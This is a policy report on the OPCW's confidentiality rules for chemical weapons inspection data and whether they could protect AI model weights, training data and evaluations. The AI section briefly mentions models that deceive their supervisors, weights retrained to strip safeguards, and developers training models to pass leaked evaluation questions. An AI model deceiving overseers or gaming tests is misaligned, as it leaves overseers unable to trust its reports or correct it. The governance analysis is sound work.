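# Confidentiality rules for arms control inspection data and whether they could protect proprietary AI models

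## Inspections, secrets and the question for AI

Confidentiality rules in arms control determine what international inspectors may collect, who may see it and what happens if it leaks. Treaties need these rules because a country can prove it is complying only by showing things to outsiders, and some of those things are valuable. Inspectors who check that a chemical factory makes no nerve gas, for example, can also learn how it makes its other products. The rules must protect enough information that governments and companies accept inspection, without letting violators withhold evidence by calling it a trade secret.

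How much a country risks depends partly on who inspects it. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reviewed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties the two sides inspect each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Whatever the inspectors learn goes straight to a rival, but the rival is exposed in the same way. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as bilateral treaties do. A country that admits those inspectors has to trust the institution's staff, its filing system and all its other member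 governments.

### The Convention and the OPCW

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any stocks and former weapons factories under international supervision. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of chemical weapons, and so many countries attached reservations that it amounted to a promise not to use them first. The Convention is much longer, and Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts 24 articles, three annexes and 766 paragraphs. Trapp, a chemist, advised on the negotiations and then worked for 13 years at the body that implements the treaty.

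That body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* gives it three organs. Every country bound by the treaty, or State Party, has a seat and a vote in the Conference, which normally meets once a year and makes the final decision on most matters. The Conference elects 41 States Parties to two-year terms on the Executive Council, which oversees the daily running of the treaty. Council seats are divided by region, and within each region some go as a rule to the countries with the largest chemical industries. These add up to 16 of the 41, so governments with many trade secrets to lose always have a strong voice there.

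The third organ is the Secretariat, the permanent staff, which includes the inspectors. Its head, the Director-General, serves a four-year term that can be renewed once. All staff members must be citizens of States Parties, but they may not take instructions from any government.

The Secretariat finds facts, and the Council and the Conference decide what those facts mean. Trapp describes the judgement on whether a country has broken the treaty as a political process in which the Council plays the central part. Governments that were not present at an inspection must therefore be able to rely on what the inspectors found, so the inspectors cannot keep everything they learn confidential.

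Before any inspector arrives, each State Party must declare its chemical weapons, its former weapons factories and the industrial sites that handle certain chemicals of concern. It does so through a National Authority, an office that liaises between the country and the OPCW, according to *Information About the Convention* by NACWC, India's National Authority. The Secretariat then routinely passes the declarations to the other States Parties.

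Inspectors then make routine visits to declared sites to confirm the figures and check that the activities there fit the treaty. Nuclear inspectors can keep something like a ledger of material, but Trapp explains that this is rarely possible with chemicals because there are too many and they vary too much. Outside the weapons stockpiles, the OPCW relies on risk-based spot checks.

In a challenge inspection, one State Party suspects another of cheating and asks the OPCW to inspect a particular place, which the accused country may never have declared. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, 31 members, vote to stop it. This is the more alarming kind of visit for anyone guarding a secret, because the accuser picks the site and may have motives of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great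 power backed the suspected violator. The OPCW can also investigate reports that someone has used chemical weapons.

### What inspectors learn at one plant

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that match that use. Inspectors at a factory that makes thiodiglycol therefore can't tell from the chemical's presence alone whether it counts as a weapon. They need to know how much the plant makes, how much it could make, and whether those amounts fit the stated use in ink.

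Those are commercial questions as well. The treaty text that NACWC publishes defines production capacity as the quantity of a specific chemical that a facility could make in a year with the process it actually uses. This is normally the output shown in test runs under conditions optimized for maximum quantity. A competitor would want that number because it gives a rough idea of how good the process is and how far the owner could cut prices.

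OPCW teams then visit the site, where they look over buildings and equipment, interview employees, read records and take photographs. They also collect samples, which they analyse on site or send to OPCW-approved outside laboratories. An experienced chemist can work out much of a process from the arrangement of reactors and pipes. Impurities in a sample can point to the catalyst or the raw material. Delivery records list suppliers and customers, and maintenance logs show which machines keep failing. Inspectors may incidentally learn things that have no bearing on weapons but that the owner spent years and a great deal of money on.

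The owner is a company that never signed the treaty. A government accepted inspection on its behalf for reasons of national security, but the company could lose the business if the details reach a rival. Much of the detail in the OPCW's confidentiality rules makes sense only because one party agrees to inspection and another bears the commercial risk.

### Three ways to protect a secret

The rules have two layers. The first, the Confidentiality Annex (in full, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*), is part of the treaty and binds every State Party. It is a few pages long and mostly states principles and duties. The second layer, the Policy on Confidentiality, is a much longer rulebook that the States Parties adopted in 1997, after years of preparatory drafting, and last revised in 2017. On classification, for example, the Annex requires the OPCW to have a system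 that sorts information by sensitivity, and the Policy sets out that system.

Both layers draw on three ways of protecting a secret. An organisation can decline to collect it, restrict the people who hold it, or punish a leak and repair the damage.

**Declining to collect** is the safest approach, since nobody can steal information from the OPCW that it never had. Under the Annex, inspectors may request only the information their task requires, and they may not record unrelated things they learn by accident. The host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant, and may shield them as long as it still demonstrates compliance. Photographs and plans that matter only for inspecting one site can be kept locked up there. But an inspection proves less when the host can cover more, because a covered machine could be either a trade secret or a violation.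 Inspectors may also remember what they are barred from recording.

**Restricting the holders** protects information after it has been collected. Within the OPCW, people may see confidential information only when a specific task requires it, whatever their rank. Each post's written description states what confidential material, if any, its holder may see. Staff members sign individual secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and the Annex forbids them to disclose secrets to unauthorised people even after that. A State Party gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory. These protections depend on people keeping their promises and on computer systems being secure against intruders. They also depend on member governments, which receive some of the same information and must protect it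 themselves.

**Punishment and repair** matter when the other protections have failed. The Director-General must promptly open an investigation if there are sufficient signs of a violation or if a State Party alleges one. Staff members who broke the rules face discipline, and in serious cases the Director-General may lift their immunity from legal action. These penalties may well deter breaches, but they do little to repair the harm. Under the Annex, the OPCW itself "shall not be held liable" for a breach by its staff, so the factory owner could receive nothing from the OPCW even if it dismissed the person responsible.

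The right mix depends on the secret. A stolen capacity figure goes out of date. A stolen process is worse, but the thief still has to build a plant, find raw materials and learn to run it, which may give a court time to step in. If a secret is fully usable as soon as someone copies it, punishment and repair can do much less.

### What an AI agreement would put at risk

AI models contain secrets of that kind. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its **model weights**. Developers train a leading model by adjusting these numbers for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training. They can also train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards against misuse. Someone who steals weights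 therefore has the finished product, not just the instructions for making it, as they would with a stolen chemical process.

**Training data** is the text, images, computer code and other material from which a model learns. Much of it comes from the public internet and is not secret. The more valuable part may be licensed archives, examples that paid experts wrote, users' conversations, and the developer's choices about what to keep and in what proportions. Training data can also contain personal information and copyrighted work, so a leak could harm people with no connection to the developer or any treaty.

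**Evaluations** test what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network or whether it deceives the people supervising it. The questions can be as sensitive as the answers, because a developer who obtains the questions in advance can train a model to pass. A detailed report of how testers got round a safeguard can help others do the same.

An inspector checking an agreement on AI might ask for any of these. Would rules like the OPCW's protect them? Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model a future AI inspectorate partly on the OPCW, but they also list ways in which the comparison fails. One is pay, since they put the salaries of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and say senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They treat this gap as a recruitment problem, but it is also a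 confidentiality problem, because inspectors who are hired from the industry and later return to it take the secrets they have learned with them. Another is the speed of change. The chemical inspection protocols of 1997 still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so a rule about what inspectors need to see could become outdated as quickly.

Their remaining contrast, that sarin has no civilian use while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, is less convincing as they put it. The OPCW has inspected factories with legitimate civilian products since its early years, and the thiodiglycol plant poses the same difficulty. Their argument does hold in that a chemist can sample a tank and identify the contents, while nobody has an equally dependable test for a dangerous AI capability. Inspectors who lack a simple test will tend to ask for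 more information, which makes it harder for them to avoid collecting data where the secrets are most valuable.

### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, there is no AI treaty to verify and no international body that verifies agreements on AI. The United States has opposed creating such a body. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press the G20, the group of major economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Three weeks later, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and for the leading countries to share what they learn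 about new dangers.

After a summit in September, Washington and Beijing announced a more limited measure, a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes the reason Trump gave reporters for going no further: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is the old worry about inspection, that the side with more to hide loses more by showing it. Good confidentiality rules might ease that worry, but they would not address his other objection, made in the same remarks, that the United States should not slow down at all.

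The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump as still opposed to global regulation and Xi as asking for the two countries to coordinate on safety. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

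Britain has gone furthest the other way. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be the aim of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent expert checks on how developers manage those risks, and use of AI for good. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Britain also wants the international agreement before it passes its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The expert checks come closest to inspection, but Burnham's office did not say in its announcement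 who would employ the experts, what developers would have to show them or what they could take away.

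## What counts as confidential and how it is classified

Information can become confidential in two ways under paragraph 2(a) of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex. A State Party can designate information that came from and is about that country as confidential, or the Director-General can decide that unauthorised disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the State Party concerned or to the mechanisms for implementing the Convention.

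A government can designate its own information as confidential without giving a reason or showing that disclosure would harm anyone. The Director-General can also make information confidential, such as a sensitive paper that a government forgot to mark, but must expect disclosure to cause some damage. The Director-General cannot overrule a government's designation, even if the information is harmless. On the Annex's wording, the right to designate does not cover what one country reports about another, so an accused government cannot make the accusation confidential.

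The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) lists four factors that the Director-General must weigh. Two favour secrecy: the damage that disclosure could do, and the selective advantage it could give to a person, a country or a company. The other two are the needs of effective verification and the benefit of publishing general information about how the treaty is working. Governments "could" consider the same factors when they designate their own information, but they don't have to. The Annex mentions only damage to a State Party or to the treaty's machinery, whereas the Policy also covers damage to companies and individual citizens, who are not parties to the treaty. The four factors appear in nearly the same words in the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), from almost two years before the Convention took effect.

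"Information" includes chemical samples as well as documents. It also includes the dust on an inspector's clothes, because a laboratory could analyse it. False statements count too, so a government can classify a declaration that later turns out to be wrong.

### The three levels

Once information is confidential, someone has to decide how sensitive it is, based only on the damage its disclosure could cause and the advantage it could give others. The resulting classification level determines how carefully people must handle the information. A separate need-to-know test determines who receives it.

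| Level | What unauthorised disclosure would do | Examples in the Policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Be "prejudicial" to the Convention, or to the interests of a State Party, a company, a government body or a citizen | General reports on verification results; routine confidential letters; internal working papers of no particular sensitivity |
| OPCW Protected | Possibly cause "substantial damage" to the same interests | Unpublished details of production processes; general information about sales and costs; inspection plans and inspection reports |
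| OPCW Highly Protected | Cause "serious damage" to the Convention, or to the same parties' national security or commercial secrets | Samples and their results; process flow diagrams; photographs and plans of a site; detailed customer lists with quantities sold |

The thresholds are loose. Nobody has attached figures to "substantial" or "serious", and the middle level covers disclosure that "may" cause damage, while the other two cover disclosure that "would". Two honest officials could easily classify the same cost estimate differently. In practice they have to rely on the examples, which the Policy lists only as things that "might" belong in each category. National declarations appear in all three lists because their level depends on how sensitive the declaring government considers them. The scale also stops at serious damage, so a customer list could carry the same label as something whose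 loss nobody could repair, such as a set of model weights.

Information below Restricted is unclassified, but not automatically public. In guidance to National Authorities, the OPCW (2008) stressed that the Secretariat also strictly controls unclassified submissions and publishes nothing from a government without that government's consent. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Deputy Director-General Melono (2024) announced a new marking, OPCW OFFICIAL, for all unclassified material. The procedures for the three confidential levels stayed the same.

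Governments classify most of the documents they send through the OPCW's secure electronic exchange system. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) reports that the Secretariat had received 2,588 documents that way since 2014, mostly industry declarations and amendments to them, and that only 13.8% were unclassified. The sample is probably skewed, because the OPCW built the system to spare governments from sending classified papers by diplomatic pouch. Only 69 States Parties had registered by April 2026, and governments with nothing to protect may have used ordinary channels. The OPCW doesn't break down the other 86% by classification level, so it is unclear whether governments overuse the highest level.

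### Who sets the level, and for how long

A government sets the classification level of the information it provides. If it sends the Secretariat something that looks confidential but has no marking, the Director-General or a delegate applies a provisional level and promptly consults the government. For the Secretariat's own documents, the author proposes a level and the Director-General or a delegate makes it final.

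During an inspection, the host can assign a level that takes effect immediately. Preferably, the host and the OPCW agree on levels in advance in the facility agreement, a standing arrangement for inspections at a particular site. If the host reveals something sensitive without naming a level, the inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected, the strongest level, until the host specifies otherwise. This creates extra work for the Secretariat, whose staff need written, case-by-case authorisation to see anything Highly Protected.

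Inspectors and analysts constantly make new documents from old ones. A new document must carry at least the highest classification level among its sources, and a higher one if the combination reveals more than the separate parts. For example, output, operating hours and purchases of raw material might each look fairly harmless, but together they could reveal the yield of a process.

Under this rule, a document's classification depends on its sources as well as its contents. Even a one-line conclusion drawn from a Highly Protected file starts out Highly Protected. The writer can mark each paragraph with its own level or move the secrets into an annex, which makes it easier to share the less sensitive parts later. The document as a whole still keeps the highest marking. The Secretariat can give a less sensitive version a lower level only if the government that supplied the secrets consents,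 or if the Director-General or the head of the OPCW's security office authorises an exception.

After an incident with a toxic chemical in the English town of Amesbury, the OPCW (2018) sent a full report to all States Parties and released an unclassified summary. Britain had requested the OPCW's visit, which presumably made it easy to agree on what to publish, but a government under suspicion has less reason to cooperate.

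Classification lasts indefinitely unless the government that supplied the information states when it should end. Other States Parties that have received an item, and Secretariat staff from branch head upwards, may ask for a lower level if they have a clear operational need, but the supplying government must consent in writing before anyone lowers or removes the classification. The Secretariat also needs a country's written consent to declassify one of its own documents if references to that country influenced the document's original level. Even declassified information needs separate approval before it can be released outside the OPCW and its member governments.

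The Annex called for clear criteria for the "justified durability" of secrecy, meaning that someone should be able to explain why a secret still needs keeping, but the OPCW's Policy sets no time limit and no fixed date for review. The Director-General must review the classification levels of the Secretariat's own documents "from time to time" and may ask governments to agree to declassify old records, but governments have no firm duty to review what they supplied. A government's submission about a process that was valuable in 1998 can therefore keep its marking until someone asks the government to declassify it, even if the process is now obsolete.

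A government can even ask for its own name to be kept confidential. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, but the OPCW (2025) names only seven in its report on 2024. The eighth asked for its name to be treated as highly protected information, so the OPCW calls it "a State Party". The OPCW was still withholding the name when the report appeared, more than two years after inspectors verified the destruction of the world's last declared stockpile in July 2023.

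### Information that has nothing to do with weapons

The Policy distinguishes information by its connection to the treaty as well as by its level of sensitivity, because sensitive information is not always relevant to an inspection. A plant's production capacity is both commercially sensitive and relevant. The owner's plans for a new shade of ink may be just as sensitive but are irrelevant to the inspection.

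Information is relevant if the OPCW needs it to do its job or if a government provides it to meet its obligations. Inspectors may record relevant information and use it in their report, however sensitive it is, as long as they protect it at the right level. If a site plan stays at the plant, the Secretariat does not classify it, but inspectors must still protect it as if it were Highly Protected during the visit.

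Inspectors may also learn irrelevant information, either because they happen to notice it or because the host reveals it deliberately. Opening a storeroom, for example, can be the quickest way to prove that nothing banned is inside. Inspectors may not record such information or pass it on, even to colleagues on the same team. If a camera or a piece of clothing has picked it up, they must return the material to the host or destroy it under the host's supervision. Any such information that still reaches the Secretariat, by mistake or by agreement, is classified as Highly Protected unless the host chooses another level.

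Finally, a host may withhold irrelevant information altogether, as far as its treaty obligations allow. Inspectors then have to accept or contest the host's claim that the information is irrelevant without seeing it.

The Policy acknowledges that the boundary can shift with the circumstances. For instance, inspectors would normally have no interest in who supplied a factory's valves, but they might if the valves were built for corrosive chemicals that the factory supposedly doesn't handle.

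### Four items from one plant

The factory discussed earlier makes thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is also a precursor of mustard gas. The OPCW's records list about 51 tonnes of thiodiglycol among the chemical weapons that governments declared and have since destroyed. Inspectors visiting the factory might come across a declaration, a process flow diagram, a customer list and a sample test result.

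The government wrote the declaration, so it chooses its classification level. It might pick Restricted if the production figures are already well known in the trade, or Highly Protected if a rival could use them. Other States Parties are entitled to the declaration in either case.

The flow diagram shows how materials move through the reactors and pipes. The Policy gives it as an example of Highly Protected information, and inspectors may well need it to check the plant's capacity. They can usually use the diagram on site and leave it there. If the same sheet shows an unrelated production line, they are not allowed to copy that part into their notes.

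The customer list's classification depends on how detailed it is. Names with the quantity sold to each are Highly Protected, while a general statement that most of the output went to ink manufacturers is closer to the commercial information listed under Protected. The inspectors may need only the general statement. If so, the names are irrelevant, and the host has a good case for covering them. That case would weaken if a large share of the output had gone to a trading company with no apparent connection to ink.

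Sample results are also Highly Protected. One test can reveal both relevant information, such as the presence of an undeclared weapons chemical, and information that is normally irrelevant, such as traces of a proprietary catalyst. Inspectors seldom face this problem, since the OPCW took and analysed samples in only six of its 200 industry inspections in 2024.

The rule on derived documents causes a problem when the team writes its inspection report. Such a report is normally Protected, according to the Policy's examples. But if it draws on the sample result, the whole report becomes Highly Protected, even if it only records that the test found nothing suspicious. That finding would then be classified at a level meant for the catalyst, unless the government agreed to a lower one.

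### When a label could hide a violation

Under the Policy, designating information as confidential must not undermine a government's duty to demonstrate compliance, and no government may use a designation to conceal a violation. But under the OPCW's guidance, each government has "ultimate authority" over the classification level of its own information, so nobody at the OPCW can remove a designation that a government has misused.

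The Policy deals with this mainly by limiting what a label can do. The Secretariat can still send States Parties the information that the treaty entitles them to receive, whatever its label. During an inspection, the host decides how sensitive a sales record is. If the host and the inspectors disagree about whether the record is relevant, they must consult fully, but if the inspectors still maintain that it is, the host may not object to its inclusion in their preliminary findings. In the thiodiglycol case, the suspicious sale to a trading company would go into the findings, and the government could have the details marked Highly Protected.

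Authority is less clear when the OPCW wants to share confidential information with an outside body such as the UN Security Council. The Director-General must ask the government concerned for written consent. A government may not withhold consent to escape its obligations under the Convention, but the Policy does not name anyone to rule on whether it has done so. The Executive Council and the Conference would be the most natural choices, because they already decide on such releases. Governments would then vote on the question, and some of them may be allies of the one under suspicion.

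Syria's case suggests that classifying a report need not keep its conclusion secret. Since 2014 the Secretariat has raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme, and 19 remained open at the end of 2024. The Director-General reported on them to the Council in notes whose reference numbers include the letters HP, for Highly Protected. The OPCW's public annual report quotes the conclusion of the last such note in 2024, that the declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". Readers outside governments cannot check most of the evidence behind that conclusion.

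Over the years, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production facility, four research and development facilities and activities with six chemical warfare agents that it had previously left out. These were its main omissions, and they did not depend on how information was classified. A government can classify only what it has handed over, so a determined violator gains more by declaring nothing, or by insisting that a building is irrelevant and keeping it closed. The rule that lets inspectors prevail over the host's objections applies only to information they have already gathered. If the host refuses access, inspectors can report that it has not demonstrated compliance, and the Council must then decide how to interpret the report.

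## Who may see the information

Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, access to an item depends on need to know, whatever the item's classification level. An inspector who works with Highly Protected samples is not entitled to see a memo about the Secretariat's internal decisions, even if it has the lower classification of Restricted, unless the job requires it. But a Highly Protected declaration can lawfully go to every government in the treaty.

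Within the Secretariat, only certain senior executives may grant access, and only to people they supervise. They must establish that the subject directly concerns the person's duties. For information classified as Protected or Highly Protected, they must also name the specific function that requires access. The Director-General can review any grant and makes the final decision on who needs to know what, so the rule that rank alone confers no access probably constrains the Director-General least.

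Supervisors cannot restrict access too tightly, because some work depends on comparing files. When one country sells a listed chemical to another, for example, the Secretariat checks the seller's declaration against the buyer's, so an analyst must see both to find discrepancies. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold that countries declared for 2023.

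### What staff members promise

Paragraphs 5 to 12 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex contain the rules for staff, including those on written post descriptions and on giving the country concerned 30 days' notice before a clearance. Under the Policy, the Secretariat also keeps a register of the staff who regularly see confidential information about each country, and it must give the same notice if a promotion or reorganisation widens someone's access. Eighty countries had declared industrial facilities by the end of 2024, so clearing one analyst to work on industry declarations from all of them could take 80 notices.

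The Annex gives governments 30 days' notice of a proposed analyst. They can complain, but the Annex does not oblige the Director-General to pick someone else. Governments have more control over inspectors, because the Convention lets a country refuse an inspector when the OPCW gives notice that it proposes to designate one. That notice also serves as the 30-day notice the Annex requires.

Paragraph 7 contains two bans, which bind the Director-General as well as other staff. The first is a lasting ban on disclosing secrets to unauthorised people. The second forbids staff to give any outside state, organisation or person information they have through their work on a State Party, whether or not it is confidential. Taken literally, the second ban would stop the Secretariat from sending declarations to other governments, which the Annex elsewhere requires. It makes sense only as a ban on individuals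 sharing information on their own initiative.

The ban covers an inspector's own government, which may well be the one most likely to ask for information. The OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* require staff members to tell the Director-General promptly if a government or anyone else outside the organization tries to make them violate their duty of loyalty. The regulations also bar staff members from helping to manage a company, or holding a financial interest in it, if their position would let them promote its interests. Staff members must disclose any financial interest in a company they deal with officially, except shareholdings that fall short of substantial control. Under the disclosure rule, an inspector could own a modest number of shares in a chemical company and inspect its plant without reporting them.

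When supervisors evaluate employees' performance, they must also consider how well the employees have protected confidential information. Pay increments depend on satisfactory evaluations, so employees have a financial reason to be careful, but this also gives them a reason not to report a misplaced file.

### A permanent ban and a five-year contract

The ban on disclosure has no end date, but each staff member's secrecy agreement expires five years after they leave. The OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), which reproduces the standard agreement, gives the same five-year term.

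The Annex, the Staff Regulations and the secrecy agreement probably bind people in different ways. The Annex is part of a treaty between governments, and no inspector is a party to it. The Staff Regulations make confidentiality a term of employment, and the duty continues after the job ends, as it does under the Annex. The secrecy agreement adds a promise signed by the individual. After a serious breach, the OPCW's Policy calls for a review of that agreement to see whether it could support legal action. The agreement stops applying five years after the person leaves, but the duty remains. Suing someone who left six years ago could therefore be harder, depending on the applicable national law.

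The negotiators may also have wanted to limit how long former staff would remain responsible for old secrets. Paragraph 7 counts against this, because it extends the ban beyond employment without a time limit. Neither the Annex nor the Policy gives a reason for choosing five years.

The Annex forbids disclosure, while the OPCW's Staff Regulations also forbid staff to use unpublished information for private advantage "at any time". A former inspector who improves a new employer's reactor from memory would therefore break the rules, even without telling anyone where the idea came from. Staff also need the Director-General's written approval to publish anything based on unpublished information.

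### Logs, numbered copies and coded names

Promises are easier to enforce if there is a record of who saw what. The Secretariat must record which staff members have had access to each confidential item, with the date and time. On computers, the log-on procedure must prevent anyone from gaining access in a colleague's name, and the Secretariat must regularly audit the access records.

Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires the registered consent of an authorised senior staff member other than the person making the copy. The Secretariat numbers every copy and records who receives it. Surplus copies go back to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records what was done. These controls work well for paper, but numbering copies does little to stop someone from photographing a screen. Investigators could still use the access log to see who had opened the file and narrow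 the list of suspects.

The Secretariat also files information about inspected and declared facilities under codes, so that a stray page does not directly identify the plant. The Annex requires this only as far as effective verification allows. Codes offer limited protection when the contents reveal which plant it is. Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent from the earlier example, is on Schedule 2, the treaty's second list of chemicals. At the end of 2024, 37 countries had reported 457 facilities for all the chemicals on that list. Few countries are likely to have many plants that make thiodiglycol, so a competitor who knew the country and the chemical could often guess the plant.

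System administrators may not need to read a file for their work, but their accounts can often open it. In 2024 the OPCW introduced software to manage and monitor these privileged accounts on a need-to-know basis. The OPCW also recorded many phishing and malware attacks that year, some of them sophisticated and aimed specifically at its staff. An attacker who takes over an employee's account gets whatever that employee is allowed to see, so strict limits on access also limit the damage from a successful attack.

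The OPCW's Office of Confidentiality and Security runs the confidentiality system from day to day, and the Office of Internal Oversight audits it, so the security office does not assess its own work. But the OPCW's Policy puts the Director-General, who heads the organisation, in charge of both the system and its auditing.

The Director-General reports to the Conference each year on how the Secretariat has handled confidential information. The report should include estimates of how many confidential items the Secretariat received, generated, stored and disseminated. It should also cover the number of clearances granted, any releases to outsiders, and any reported losses or alleged breaches. Governments could use these figures to notice if, for example, clearances were growing much faster than the workload.

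### Laboratories and observers

Some people outside the OPCW's staff also need access, and the largest group works at the laboratories that analyse samples. At the end of 2024 the OPCW had designated 30 laboratories for environmental samples and 18 for biomedical ones. A laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement that binds each person it names as a recipient, and the Secretariat must notify the country that the information concerns. The laboratory receives only what it needs for the analysis, and afterwards it destroys or returns the samples. Anyone at the laboratory needs written authorisation from the Director-General or a delegate to share the information with another outsider.

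A challenge inspection can bring in an observer whom the host would trust even less, sent by the accusing country. The observer may attend only if the host agrees, and may see some confidential information. The observer's government is fully responsible for the observer's conduct and must have legal penalties available for a breach, so the host has to rely on its accuser to enforce them.

### What every government receives

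Paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex entitles each State Party to the data it needs "to be assured of the continued compliance" of the others. The Secretariat must routinely provide these data, which include States Parties' initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the Convention requires every State Party to receive.

The Policy describes this as an unconditional need to know. A government doesn't have to explain why it wants another country's declaration, and Secretariat staff don't decide case by case whether to send it. A high classification level affects only how the Secretariat sends the declaration. For Protected and Highly Protected material, the Secretariat should record the number of copies and who received each one.

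In a note on its secure electronic exchange system, the OPCW (2025) lists "biannually distributed redacted declarations" among the documents that registered users may receive, along with an annual report on verification. The word "redacted" suggests that the Secretariat removes some details before it distributes declarations. The Annex also requires the Secretariat to put the contents of inspection reports into less sensitive form, if necessary, before sending them outside the Secretariat and the inspected country.

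A government that wants more than the routine data, for instance to clarify a suspicion about a neighbour, needs approval from the Director-General or one designated senior official, who must confirm the need. Any country that supplied the information or is its subject must also agree.

The routine exchange of declarations is not fully reciprocal. Of the treaty's 193 members, 113 had no industrial facilities on the OPCW's list at the end of 2024, but they have the same right as other members to see other countries' declarations. In a bilateral treaty, a side that misuses what it learns can expect the other side to do the same, but many of these governments would have little to fear from such retaliation.

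### What governments must do with it

Article VII(6) of the Convention requires governments to keep confidential any information they receive in confidence. They may use it only in connection with their rights and obligations under the treaty, so a government may not give a competitor's production figures to one of its own companies. The Annex also requires governments to handle the information according to its classification level.

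Governments largely decide for themselves how to protect OPCW information. The OPCW's Policy allows for differences in practice, but under it governments should generally protect the information at least as well as national secrets of comparable sensitivity. Protection could therefore be very strong in one country and basic in another. On request, a government must explain how it handles OPCW information and name the individuals who have received it. The Director-General could ask all governments for regular reports, but the Policy does not require this. It also gives the OPCW's auditors no right to visit a ministry and check its answers.

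The treaty therefore controls the same document much more tightly in The Hague than in the capitals that receive it. In 2024, Deputy Director-General Melono told the body that handles confidentiality disputes that the support of States Parties was essential to the system's integrity. The OPCW counted 10 incidents that year in which States Parties made errors in handling confidential information, down from 25 the year before, and it credits the fall to training for national officials. The fall is encouraging, but the count can include only errors the OPCW learned about, and it might never learn about a file left open in a national ministry.

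### Release to everyone else

The rules are stricter for sharing information outside the OPCW and its member governments, which the OPCW calls "release", than for sharing it among them, which it calls "dissemination". The Director-General may publish unclassified information on his or her own authority if it describes the treaty's general operation or the organisation itself, or if the country concerned has agreed. Publishing any other unclassified information requires a decision by the Executive Council or the Conference.

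The OPCW can release confidential information to an outsider if the country it concerns requests this or expressly consents. Otherwise, the Council or the Conference must decide that the recipient has a clear need to know and that the release serves the Convention. The Director-General must also confirm that the recipient can protect the material, and must agree on how it will do so. The OPCW may set strict conditions, such as requiring the recipient to return or destroy a document by a set date, or only projecting it on a screen during a meeting.

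The OPCW can release information much more easily when the state concerned consents. In 2024 its experts went to Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, to investigate a reported chemical incident near the front line. Two laboratories found the riot control agent CS in a grenade and soil samples, and the OPCW published the full report because Ukraine asked it to. Syria's government would not deal with the OPCW team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks, but a 2018 Conference decision gave the team authority to share information with the international body that helps prosecute serious crimes committed in Syria. The team shares it under an agreement on storage and handling.

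The distinction between release and dissemination can produce odd results. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the Convention, so each may already have a declaration that the OPCW could not give to the Security Council without consent or a vote. The stricter rules for release make sense for newspapers and companies, which have no treaty duties, but they offer much less protection against a government that already has the document and ignores its duties.

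### An inspector joins a rival

The OPCW limits staff to seven years' service, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Suppose an inspector spends several days at the thiodiglycol plant and studies its process flow diagram, which stays in a locked cabinet on site, as the rules encourage. Two years later the inspector leaves the OPCW, and a rival manufacturer offers them a job. Neither the Annex nor the Policy forbids them to accept it.

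The inspector may not reveal the process or use it for private advantage. The secrecy agreement reinforces these duties for five years after the inspector leaves the OPCW. After that, only the permanent duties apply.

Proving that the inspector leaked the diagram is harder. The Secretariat's logs record which files the inspector opened in The Hague, but the diagram was never sent there. If the rival's yields improve, its own chemists may be responsible. The OPCW's Policy provides for legal action against a company that profits from a breach, but the government with jurisdiction would have to bring it, possibly against one of its own manufacturers. The need-to-know rule helps mainly by limiting how much an inspector can leak, since inspectors cannot pass on the secrets of plants they never visited or read about.

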